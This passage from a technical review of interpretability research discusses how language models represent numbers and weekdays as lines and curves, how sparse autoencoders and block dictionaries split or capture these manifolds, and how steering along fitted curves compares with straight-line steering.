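| v₁, at the second number | 46.0% | 0% |
| v₂, at the second number | 0% | 79.0% |
| v₁ and v₂ separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows are a reason for suspicion. Makelov and colleagues associated an illusion with directions that work much better than the whole activation containing them, and the researchers found u with the same search method. They concede that shortcuts are possible. Two results support u: a second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction, and the position along it varies smoothly with the size of the number.

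The results for the plane are more secure. Its two directions were found separately, and v₂ is the top principal component, so no search could have tailored it to the output. The plane also works nearly as well as the whole activation at that point. When the researchers set its two coordinates to chosen values, Qwen's answers changed as the straight boundary predicts.

Qwen applies this boundary in two steps, using two groups of six neurons, although it could do so in one. In layer 14, some of the neurons respond only when the numbers lie in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers within such a range. The neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that holds for all two-digit numbers, and write it to a single direction. Copying that direction succeeded every time when the first number differed and 65.5% of the time when the second did. Freezing the 12 neurons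 greatly weakened the effect of patching the plane.

Given three numbers, Qwen appears to mark whether the second and third are each the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 55, the mark would be "yes" at 70 and "no" at 55. The last number marked "yes" is the maximum, and Hindupur and colleagues suggest that Qwen finds it this way, though they did not work out the mechanism. At the third number, three directions represent the three sizes, and MLP neurons again make local comparisons. The patches shifted the scores of the possible answers but seldom changed the answer, so the evidence is weaker than for two numbers. The direction for the second number had little effect at the third, presumably because Qwen had compared the first two numbers one step earlier.

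The experiments also left out the pairs for which a line is least likely to be enough. In every patching example, the numbers differed by more than 10 and began with different digits. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 98 and 99 is about a ninth of the gap between 10 and 11, yet Qwen gets both comparisons right. It might use the same line very precisely, or, when two numbers are close, it might compare their digits or use the circles.

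### Order along a line, identity in the rest

If a line is enough for comparison, the rest of the curve may serve another purpose. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) propose that one component of the manifold encodes the order of the numbers and the rest encodes each number's identity. They wanted to explain why edits along a straight line and edits along a manifold can both work.

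A minimal model with one attention layer and no MLP reads a list of up to 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and outputs the largest so far at each step. Each number i has a learned vector E_i with 128 entries. The attention from the current number q to each number k in the list depends on the inner product E_q·E_k. The output layer then scores each possible answer j by the inner product of the attention layer's output with another learned vector, U_j.

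To work, the model must attend most to the maximum m. Since q is in the list, E_q·E_m must be larger than E_q·E_q whenever q is smaller than m. This is possible only if E_m is longer than E_q, so larger numbers need longer vectors. The shortest vectors that do this with a given margin all lie on one ray. But the output layer has no constant terms, so it would give the same answer for every vector on that ray. The vectors therefore need a second component.

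Let p be a unit vector along the order direction, and split each number's vector into a part along p and a part perpendicular to it:

Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ, with rᵢ·p = 0

In the inner product of two such vectors, the mixed terms are zero, so

E_q·E_m = a_q a_m + r_q·r_m

Subtracting the same expression for a smaller number k gives the margin by which m wins the attention:

E_q·E_m − E_q·E_k = a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q·(r_m − r_k)

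The first term depends only on order, and the second is interference from the other component. If a_q = 2, a_m = 6 and a_k = 5, the first term is 2, so the interference can reverse the choice only if it is below −2. In the trained model, the first term was larger than the interference for more than 99% of combinations, but for only 45% of those in which m and k were neighbors. The output layer's scores split in the same way, and there the perpendicular component determines which number the model outputs.

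Hindupur and colleagues tested this split by taking the first principal component as p and patching one component at a time. Suppose the largest number so far is 300 and a 500 comes later. Replacing the 300's order component with that of 800 should make the model keep answering 300 after the 500 appears. Replacing the other component instead should make the model answer 800, but only until the 500 appears.

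| Patch | Order transferred | Identity transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Order component | 40% | under 1% |
| Remaining component | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Each patch therefore changed one function and barely affected the other. The order patch often failed when the competing number was close in size, because the model then split its attention between the two numbers.

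A linear probe predicted the numbers' values with an R² of 0.981, but its direction was about 78 degrees from p (cosine similarity 0.216). An analyst who used the probe to find the direction the model uses to compare numbers would have chosen the wrong one. A probe can combine many small clues to a number's value, including those in the identity component, whereas the attention layer depends on the direction with the largest effect on its scores.

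The argument shows why the model needs a second component, but not why that component is curved, since a straight line that misses the origin would also work. With Eᵢ = (aᵢ, 1) and U_j = (2a_j, −a_j²), the score for answer j is aᵢ² − (aᵢ − a_j)², which is highest when j = i. The same curved component also appeared in a version trained with a different output layer, for which a ray would have been enough. Changing the attention scores to depend on distance instead of inner products made the order direction disappear. The order direction therefore results from how this model compares numbers, but the reason for the curve remains unknown.

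Hindupur, Fel and Ba stress that they have shown only that such a split can arise, not that it is common in deep networks. The Qwen experiments are weak evidence that it occurs there too. When the second number differed, copying the whole layer 13 activation at its last digit made Qwen choose the intended position, but the complete answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Qwen often combined the first digit of the number in the prompt with the last digit of the patched-in one. For example, it answered 30 when the number was 33 and the patch came from 70. Copying v₂ alone gave the complete right answer 78.5% of the time, so this direction changed the order and left the digits mostly unchanged. A full test would also copy everything except v₂, which should change the digits without changing which position Qwen chooses.

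### A test with tangents

Researchers have to study one calculation at a time to identify order and identity components. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) proposes a more general way to separate linear components from curved ones, without first finding either. The method uses the tangent space, the directions in which a point can move while staying, to a first approximation, on the manifold.

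A point on a ray can move only along the ray, which is also the direction from the origin to the point. The point therefore lies in its own tangent space, and projecting it onto that space changes nothing. A point on a circle centered at the origin can move only at right angles to its radius. For the point (cos θ, sin θ), the tangent direction is (−sin θ, cos θ), and their inner product is zero, so projection removes the point entirely. If an activation is the sum of some rays and some circles in perpendicular subspaces, then

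h = P_T h + P_N h

where P_T projects onto the tangent space and P_N onto everything perpendicular to it. The tangent part contains the rays and the normal part contains the circles.

Mackey and colleagues estimate the tangent space by taking small differences between similar input tokens and using the network's derivatives to calculate how these would change the activation. They checked the method on a network with a 16-dimensional residual stream, which performed addition modulo 53 and rebuilt a sparse list of eight numbers. The network did the addition with two circles, which took up four dimensions, and stored the list in another eight. When they kept only the tangent part of the activations, the list was preserved almost perfectly but addition fell to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved addition and badly damaged the list.

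The result is clean, but the case was easy because the circles were nearly perfect and the network, unlike a language model, had enough dimensions to keep everything perpendicular. The test also separates rays from other shapes, which isn't quite the same as separating straight from curved. If the strength of a weekday can vary, its circle fills a plane, every point lies in its own tangent space, and the weekday counts as linear. But points on a straight line that misses the origin have a component normal to the line.

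In language models, Mackey and colleagues used the J-lens to read words from the tangent and normal parts of the activation, and checked how highly the expected word ranked on six sets of prompts. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part gave better rankings than the whole activation on five sets and equal rankings on the sixth, which involved poetry. In OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, the tangent part also did better than the whole activation on prompts about translation, typing errors and word associations. On arithmetic, however, the normal part did better than the whole activation in OLMo, while in LLaMA the whole activation did better than either part alone. Results on prompts that required several factual steps varied between models.

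These findings suggest that most readable content is linear and that arithmetic is a partial exception, at least in two of the three models. But the J-lens is a linear map, so it may be better at reading linear content. The researchers also read words from the projected activations without running the rest of the model on them, so the language-model results don't show which part the models use.

### What the accounts predict

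Apart from Mackey and colleagues' comparison, the evidence for curves and the evidence for lines come from different models as well as different tasks. The addition results are for GPT-J and Llama, and the comparison results are for Qwen. This matters because *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that how much attention heads rearrange curves differs substantially between Gemma and Qwen models, even when probes read the variable equally well. It also found that removing a manifold's three main directions damaged the probes far more than removing random ones. This result shows where the information is but doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

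None of these studies tested questions such as "What month is four months before March?" or "Which comes later in the year, March or October?" Their results lead to different predictions:

| Result | Prediction for questions about months |
|---|---|
| Clock algorithm (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | If the model applies it to the month circle, counting back from March is no harder than counting back from July |
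| Shared addition (Feucht and colleagues) | Accuracy drops when the count passes January, and the circles for ordinary numbers control the answer |
| Comparison along a line (the Qwen study) | Moving March past October along one direction makes the model choose March as the later month |
| Order and identity (the minimal model) | Copying everything except that direction from May makes the model say "May" wherever it would have said "March", without changing which position wins |
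| Tangent test (Mackey and colleagues) | If the model uses a circle of fixed size, the normal part is enough to answer; if it uses a ray, the tangent part is |

An edit that gives one number two conflicting values would separate the accounts more directly. A researcher could take a model's activation for 34 and move it along the order direction to where 76 belongs, leaving the circles unchanged. The researcher would then ask the model to choose the larger of this number and 50 in one prompt, and to add 5 to it in another. If comparison uses the line and addition uses the circles, the model should treat the edited number as larger than 50 but give 39 as the sum. If both calculations use the line, the sum should be 81. If both need the whole curve, both answers should become unreliable, because the edited activation lies off the curve. The last digit of the sum is the best measure, because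 in GPT-J the circle with period 100 overlaps with the straight component, so an edit to the line may also change the tens digit.

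## How well sparse dictionaries help an analyst find structure

Researchers who studied how models add and compare numbers knew from the start which variables to look for, but an analyst who opens an unfamiliar model does not. A sparse dictionary is useful mainly because it supplies a list of candidate variables without needing labeled data. Gurnee and colleagues got their first clues about line breaks this way.

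### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This distinction resembles the one between orientation and manipulation.

They use this distinction to explain why published results on sparse autoencoders conflict. In the main negative results, researchers chose a concept in advance and then tried to detect it, steer a model toward it or make a model forget it. The positive results came from using autoencoders to find concepts that researchers had not specified. For example, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the features that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced a larger number of statistically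 significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful.

Another example comes from a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the active features included one for words that rhyme with "it" and one for "rabbit", which later ended the second line. The model had apparently planned its rhyme before starting the line, and interventions supported this.

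Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. First, a dictionary's feature strengths can't contain more information than the activation they come from, so they add little to a classifier trained with plenty of labels. Second, errors matter less in discovery. A feature that misses a third of the relevant texts is a poor detector, but it may still suggest a useful concept to a researcher, who can then label the data for that concept directly and no longer needs the feature.

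The distinction is sensible, but there is little positive evidence. Movva is a lead author of both the position paper and the headline study. The features in the headline study describe patterns in text that predict clicks, and these patterns need not be variables that any model computes with. The rhyme example is orientation in the sense used here, but Peng and colleagues don't compare it with the results of another method.

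### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

Much of the negative evidence comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token, selected the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those entries. They compared this with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activation itself.

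Trying many dictionaries and reporting only the best test score makes dictionaries look better than they are. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who chooses from several methods the one that does best on validation data. They then compared the practitioner's test scores with and without sparse probes among those methods.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would pick a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would fall slightly. The team had expected features to help more when data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels, but sparse probes gave no average benefit in any condition. Sparse probes also often generalized worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on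 French translations because it was not active on the French phrase.

Weak baselines can make sparse probes look more useful than they are. Sparse probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. This share rose to 19.6% when the probes could use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also read the whole text.

These tests gave every method labels, so they are poor evidence of how well dictionaries help an analyst find structure. Two side results are more relevant. In a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical text was also active on many sentences labeled as grammatical. Most of those sentences were mislabeled, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of the collection. In a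 collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a feature that separated the two was active mainly on punctuation, which led the team to notice that ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and human texts more often ended in a space.

Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that ordinary logistic regression could expose both flaws, and they count this as evidence against dictionaries. The result shows that dictionaries weren't necessary, but in both cases the team had noticed the flaw through a feature, so they already knew what to look for when they tried logistic regression. The regression also relied on the collections' labels, which an analyst exploring a model doesn't have.

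An analyst who searches for features by their descriptions can miss relevant ones. In the same study, a feature that recognized Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### How a curve appears in a dictionary

If a dictionary rebuilds activations accurately, the shape of every manifold must still be present in its strengths. The problem is whether an analyst can see it there. Bhalla and colleagues define the best case, which they call capture. A dictionary captures a manifold if one small set S of entries rebuilds every point h on it to within some error ε:

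‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, with i in S

S must stay the same along the whole manifold and contain no more entries than a fixed limit, ideally the manifold's embedding dimension k. They prove that an ideal sparse decoder achieves capture if it reconstructs well, the dictionary contains k entries that span the manifold's subspace, and the inner product of any two entries in the dictionary has a magnitude of at most μ, where

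μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Inner products must stay below 0.33 for a circle, where k = 2, and below 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions, like Claude's representation of character count.

An ordinary dictionary can't both meet this condition and capture a circle centered at the origin. Its strengths are never negative, so two entries can rebuild only the wedge between them, and the full circle needs at least three. Among any three directions in a plane, some pair has an inner product of magnitude 0.5 or more. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because its ideal decoder can use negative strengths. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of a good dictionary than as a prediction of what training produces.

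When a dictionary doesn't capture a manifold, its features tile the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, different stretches of the manifold activate almost entirely different features. For example, seven features might each respond to one day of the week. In dilution, the sets of active features overlap heavily, but no small group of features accounts for the whole manifold.

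They tested this on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, six each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was a sum of points from a few of these manifolds, in 128 dimensions. They trained dictionaries of 512 entries and varied how many entries could be active at once. The dictionaries captured the manifolds best with about four active entries. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, they became diluted. An analyst studying a real model can't know the right number in advance, because it depends on manifolds they haven't found yet.

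One study trained sparse dictionaries of five designs on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each of several known manifolds, it built a group of dictionary entries by repeatedly adding the most helpful one, and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction leveled off only when the group had many more entries than the manifold's embedding dimension, so these dictionaries dilute each manifold across many entries.

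In most dictionaries, some of the features for years peaked every ten years, in effect detecting the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. An analyst who found only a feature for years ending in 7 would have no reason to suspect that the years lie in order along a curve. The boundaries between weekday features also depended on the design of the dictionary, so they are partly a property of the tool.

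### Putting the pieces back together

An analyst can try to regroup features by how they activate together. Raw counts mislead, because a very common feature occurs alongside everything. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is

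p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ cᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number cᵢ accounts for how common feature i is, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between i and j. If everything else stays the same, switching feature j on multiplies the odds that i is active by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A link of 0.5 makes the odds about 7.4 times as high, while a link of −0.5 cuts them to about 14% of what they were.

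Features that capture a manifold together should have positive links, while features that shatter it should have negative links, since a Monday feature and a Thursday feature rarely apply to the same token. Diluted manifolds produce a mixture of the two. The method therefore looks for groups of features with strong links, whether positive or negative.

The team compared five ways of measuring whether features belong together, using three features each for colors, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links separated the three groups cleanly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Similarity of direction did not separate them cleanly, which may be one reason Engels and colleagues, who grouped features by direction, found so few interpretable groups. Nine features chosen with the help of labels are too few to rank the methods, and the comparison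 gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

A dictionary is more trustworthy if a second attempt produces the same features. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64 text in a small dictionary became three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail and the splitting eventually stopped at a definitive list.

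*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether sparse dictionaries give a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic, with no entry that can be divided further. The paper compares eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

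They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half its size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. An analyst with the smaller dictionary would therefore miss the feature rather than see a blurred version of it.

To test whether dictionary entries can be broken into smaller parts, the team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein decomposed into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original entry from five options 73% of the time.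 The sparsity penalty encourages combining several features into one entry, as in the earlier example of "we".

The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts do not fully account for an Einstein feature. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on the idea that a larger dictionary will reveal the model's real units. Leask and colleagues advise analysts to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. That is reasonable when the task is known, but someone exploring a new model has no task to guide the choice.

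Manifolds could make larger dictionaries a poor investment. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how to divide N entries among the features of a model. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and nᵢ entries reduce its loss to Lᵢ(nᵢ), training minimizes

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

When every feature is a single direction, a second dictionary entry for the same feature is useless, so the N entries in a dictionary go to the N most common features, one each. If a feature lies along a curve, extra entries can keep reducing the loss by tiling the curve more finely. A thousandth entry for a very common curve may then reduce the loss more than the first entry for a rare feature.

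Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n dictionary entries represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features captured grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large captures about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single very common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million entries captured only 3 million features.

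Real dictionaries probably do better than this. When Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on hollow spheres, where every point has the same length, adding entries kept helping, with β around 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. When they let the length vary, as the strength of a concept does in real activations, improvement stopped at about two entries per dimension, one for each sign. They consider this the strongest argument against runaway tiling. Runaway tiling would also produce many live entries pointing in nearly the same direction, but they found few in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The counting features in Claude are consistent with these results, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way.

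The value of α is less certain. The estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 comes from how fast activation frequencies fall in Gemma dictionaries, but the measured slopes, from −0.57 to −0.74, would make α negative in the paper's own formula. This measurement therefore doesn't settle which case applies.

### Groups of directions as the unit

An alternative to regrouping features afterward is to train the dictionary with groups from the start. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* explains why single directions split. Suppose a feature fills d dimensions, has strength t, and at most k entries may be active for it. If k is smaller than d, the number of entries needed to keep the error below ε is at least

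C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

for some constant C. On a circle of radius 1 with one active entry at a time, an error below 0.1 takes 32 entries, and an error below 0.05 takes 63. With two active at a time, four entries at right angles rebuild every point exactly. But even then, the paper proves, an L1 penalty makes extra directions worthwhile.

Its remedy is to give each unit a block of r directions. The encoder computes r coordinates for every block, keeps the s blocks with the longest coordinate vectors, and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes

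average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ ‖D_gE_g‖∗

where E_g and D_g are the encoder and decoder of block g. The norm ‖·‖∗ adds up the singular values of a matrix, so the penalty shrinks dimensions that a block doesn't need. Nothing in the objective rewards sparsity inside a block.

The main test, on GPT-2, compared a dictionary of 4,096 blocks of six directions with standard dictionaries of the same total size. Several measures concern absorption, a fault in which the main feature for a concept is inactive on some inputs because other features cover them. For instance, a feature for words starting with E might be inactive on "Einstein", so its label would have exceptions that the analyst can't see.

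| Measure | Blocks | Best standard dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, ten families such as weekdays and colors | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member, using at most six directions | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

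The first three rows show a large improvement for an analyst who wants to find a whole variable in one place. In Mistral-7B, the researchers selected 77 entries of a standard dictionary, but only eight blocks, for their responses to month names. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a block that holds many values is harder to summarize in a phrase. A block can also hold several variables. One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions inside it, so an analyst would have to divide it again.

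Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, arrive at a similar design from the idea that an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. If each manifold lies in its own subspace of b dimensions, the most probable decomposition under their assumptions minimizes

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the block-sparse featurizers approximate it in three ways. The first keeps the k longest blocks. The second does the same but forces the directions within each block to be perpendicular. The third shrinks every block and removes those that reach zero.

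On synthetic sums of known manifolds, a single block recovered 93–97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, while the best-matching unit of a standard dictionary recovered about 53%. The test's design favors blocks, because the data fit their assumptions and a single direction can't reconstruct a sphere.

Fel and colleagues ran a fairer test on real activations. They counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, including the bits that specify which units are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes 239. But blocks allow less freedom to combine directions. In the vision model DINOv3, the description was shortest with two to four directions per block. Even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

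This is the basis for the claim that concepts typically have two to four dimensions, and it may not hold for language models. For example, three-dimensional blocks would split Claude's six-dimensional representation of character count.

The same team also revisited the neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that detect curves at different orientations. These neurons and the entries of a standard dictionary each cover a narrow range of angles, but one block covered all 360 degrees as a connected region. The block's contribution was a rippled loop, with 59% of the variance in a wave that repeats once per turn, 18% in one that repeats twice and 12% in one that repeats three times. Researchers already knew about the curve detectors, so this result is only a check on the method. The blocks for lighting and shadows that the team found in DINOv3 are better evidence that the method can find variables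 nobody had named.

### Concepts as regions

Blocks are flat and have no boundaries to mark where a concept ends. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that concepts are bounded regions. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Some entries were much more similar to each other than random directions would be, and others came in opposite pairs, so the dictionary did not look like a collection of nearly perpendicular directions. A few entries that encoded position were active almost everywhere.

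Under their alternative, each concept family has a set of landmarks, such as kinds of animals. An activation contains a weighted average of the landmarks in each relevant family, and the averages add up:

h = Σ Aᵢzᵢ, where the entries of each zᵢ are at least 0 and sum to 1

The columns of Aᵢ are the landmarks of family i. An image patch might combine points near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colors and "fluffy" among textures. For weekdays, the landmarks would be the seven days, and the region would be the filled heptagon with those days at its corners. Unlike a ray, a region is bounded, so no point in it can represent Tuesday more strongly than the Tuesday landmark does.

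Attention is a possible mechanism because each head's weights are positive and sum to 1, so the layer's output is a sum of weighted averages. But the vectors a head averages change with every input, so averaging alone doesn't produce landmarks that stay the same across images. The other evidence is preliminary. About ten landmarks per image rebuilt the activations as well as the sparse dictionary did. Straight lines between activations left the region where the data lie, while paths through neighboring activations stayed close to it.

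If the proposal is right, an analyst can't always identify the concepts from one layer's activations. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles but also the sum of three line segments. From the hexagon alone, an analyst can't tell whether the model has two variables with three landmarks each or three variables with two each. The outputs of individual attention heads might distinguish the two cases.

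The DINOv2 dictionary also contained features that would mislead an analyst who judged them by where they are active. For many kinds of object, one of the features most useful for classification was active everywhere except on the object. This feature stopped being active when the object was removed from the image, so it was not the background detector it appears to be. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts.

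### The work before a first hypothesis

The methods differ in how much work they require in advance and how much they require for each new question.

| Starting point | Preparation | Work for each question | What the analyst may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | None | Read what activates each neuron or what it writes | Variables spread over many neurons, and the output of attention heads |
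| Sparse dictionary | Train on hundreds of millions of activations or more | Read the features active on a few prompts | The variable that several features share |
| Blocks of directions | Similar to a sparse dictionary | Plot positions inside the active blocks | Separate variables in one block |
| Subspaces found without labels | Train a rotation of the activations | Compare inputs that are close within a subspace | Small variables |
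| Subspace for a named variable | None | Build labeled examples or pairs of prompts | Anything the analyst didn't name |
| Manifold for a named variable | None | Build examples across the whole range of values and fit a shape | Anything the analyst didn't name |

Building a dictionary takes a lot of computation up front, mostly to run the language model and collect its activations. In the subspace-aware study, collecting activations from Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as the training calculations. But analysts can reuse a dictionary for every later question, and public ones already exist for some Gemma and Llama models. With a dictionary available, an analyst can sometimes form a first hypothesis just by reading a list of active features.

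Before computing a labeled subspace or manifold, an analyst has to think of the variable, which is harder than the computation itself. If that takes weeks of wrong guesses, a dictionary can still save time, even with bad labels and split features. The probing results suggest that the dictionary adds little when the analyst already has a good guess.

Neurons are the strongest alternative to sparse dictionaries for this first step, if Cammarata's estimates hold up in other models. An analyst could also have used neurons to find most of the clearest counting features in Gemma 3 4B.

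None of these studies measured how long analysts take to reach a correct hypothesis with different tools. In a direct test, organizers would train a model to rely on a variable that only they know, then give each team either the model's neurons, a sparse dictionary or a block dictionary. Each team would propose a variable and predict the result of a patch. The organizers could then compare how many hours each team worked before its first correct prediction, including time spent on features that didn't help.

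## Which view works best for changing a model's behaviour

An analyst who has found a variable may want to swap in its value from another input, remove it, or move it gradually from one value to another. A subspace is usually enough for the first two. The three views give different results mainly for gradual changes, where the analyst has to choose values that the model did not produce.

### Swapping and removing a value

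A patched weekday activation already lies on the circle, so the analyst doesn't need to know the curve's shape. Substituting the average activation for a class, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts, works for nearly the same reason. The average of several points on a curve lies inside it, but only slightly if the class covers a short stretch. If the activations for Friday covered a seventh of the circle evenly, their average would be 0.97 of the radius from the centre.

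A swap is harder with features because several of them encode the same variable. Suppose an analyst tries to change Tuesday to Friday by adding the Friday direction without removing the Tuesday one. The sum, v₁ + v₄, has length 0.45 and points midway between Wednesday and Thursday. To get Friday, the analyst must also subtract v₁, which requires knowing that the two features belong to one variable.

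Removing a variable also requires deleting a whole subspace, because deleting a single direction leaves part of the variable behind. On the weekday circle, deleting the Tuesday direction removes Tuesday's vector completely but leaves Monday's with 78% of its length. Knowing the curve adds little, because every point on the circle stands for some day and the only neutral point in the plane is the center.

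### What a straight path does to a circle

Straight steering can fail between two values because the line between them cuts across the inside of the curve. If two points v and w on a circle of radius 1 are an angle δ apart, the squared length of their midpoint is

‖(v + w)/2‖² = (2 + 2 cos δ)/4 = cos²(δ/2)

Monday and Thursday are 6π/7 apart, so their midpoint has length cos(3π/7), or about 0.22, as given earlier. The loss of length is much smaller for days closer together.

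| Days apart | Length at the midpoint | Distance along the circle divided by straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.38 |

Suppose a later layer scores each day by five times its inner product with the activation, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday together get 97% of the probability. At the midpoint of the straight line they get 58%, and the other five days share the rest.

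On a flat circle, the straight path at least passes the days in the right order, but on a rippled curve it may not. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced along the four-dimensional curve from earlier, (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday has an inner product of 0.22 with each of those two days but only 0.03 with Tuesday and Wednesday. Monday has the highest score for the first half of the path and Thursday for the second half, so the answer jumps straight from Monday to Thursday.

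Extrapolation fails differently, because it cannot reach Thursday. Adding α(v₁ − v₀) to Monday's vector, v₀, gives Tuesday at α = 1. As α grows, the vector's angle approaches 115.7 degrees, which is closest to Wednesday, and further increases mainly make the vector longer.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The experiment had four steps:

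1. Take activations from layer 28, reduce them to 64 principal components, and average them over all prompts with the same answer.
2. Fit a cubic spline, which is a smooth curve, through these averages in their natural order.
3. Fit a second curve through the model's average outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, with one extra entry for all other tokens.
4. For each pair of answers, move the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, and record how the output changes.

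If h₀ and h₁ are the two averages, the straight path is

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, with t running from 0 to 1

For the curved path, let u₀ and u₁ be the positions of the two averages along the spline, and let s be the function that turns a position into an activation:

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Probability moved smoothly from each answer to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-neighboring answers, a jump that Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens had more probability than any single answer, as one would expect if little of the variable's signal was left.

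To measure how natural the outputs were, the team used the Bhattacharyya distance between two sets of probabilities p and q:

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

For example, if the model splits its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the nearest natural output puts all the probability on Monday, the distance is −log √0.5, or 0.35. The energy of a path is the sum of the distances from its outputs to the nearest points on the output curve, so lower is better.

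| Task | Energy of the straight path | Energy along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, following the curve reduced the energy by a factor of 2.8.

The team also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was. For weekdays, the curve had an R² of 0.77 with the search's path and 0.42 with the straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the match was far from complete.

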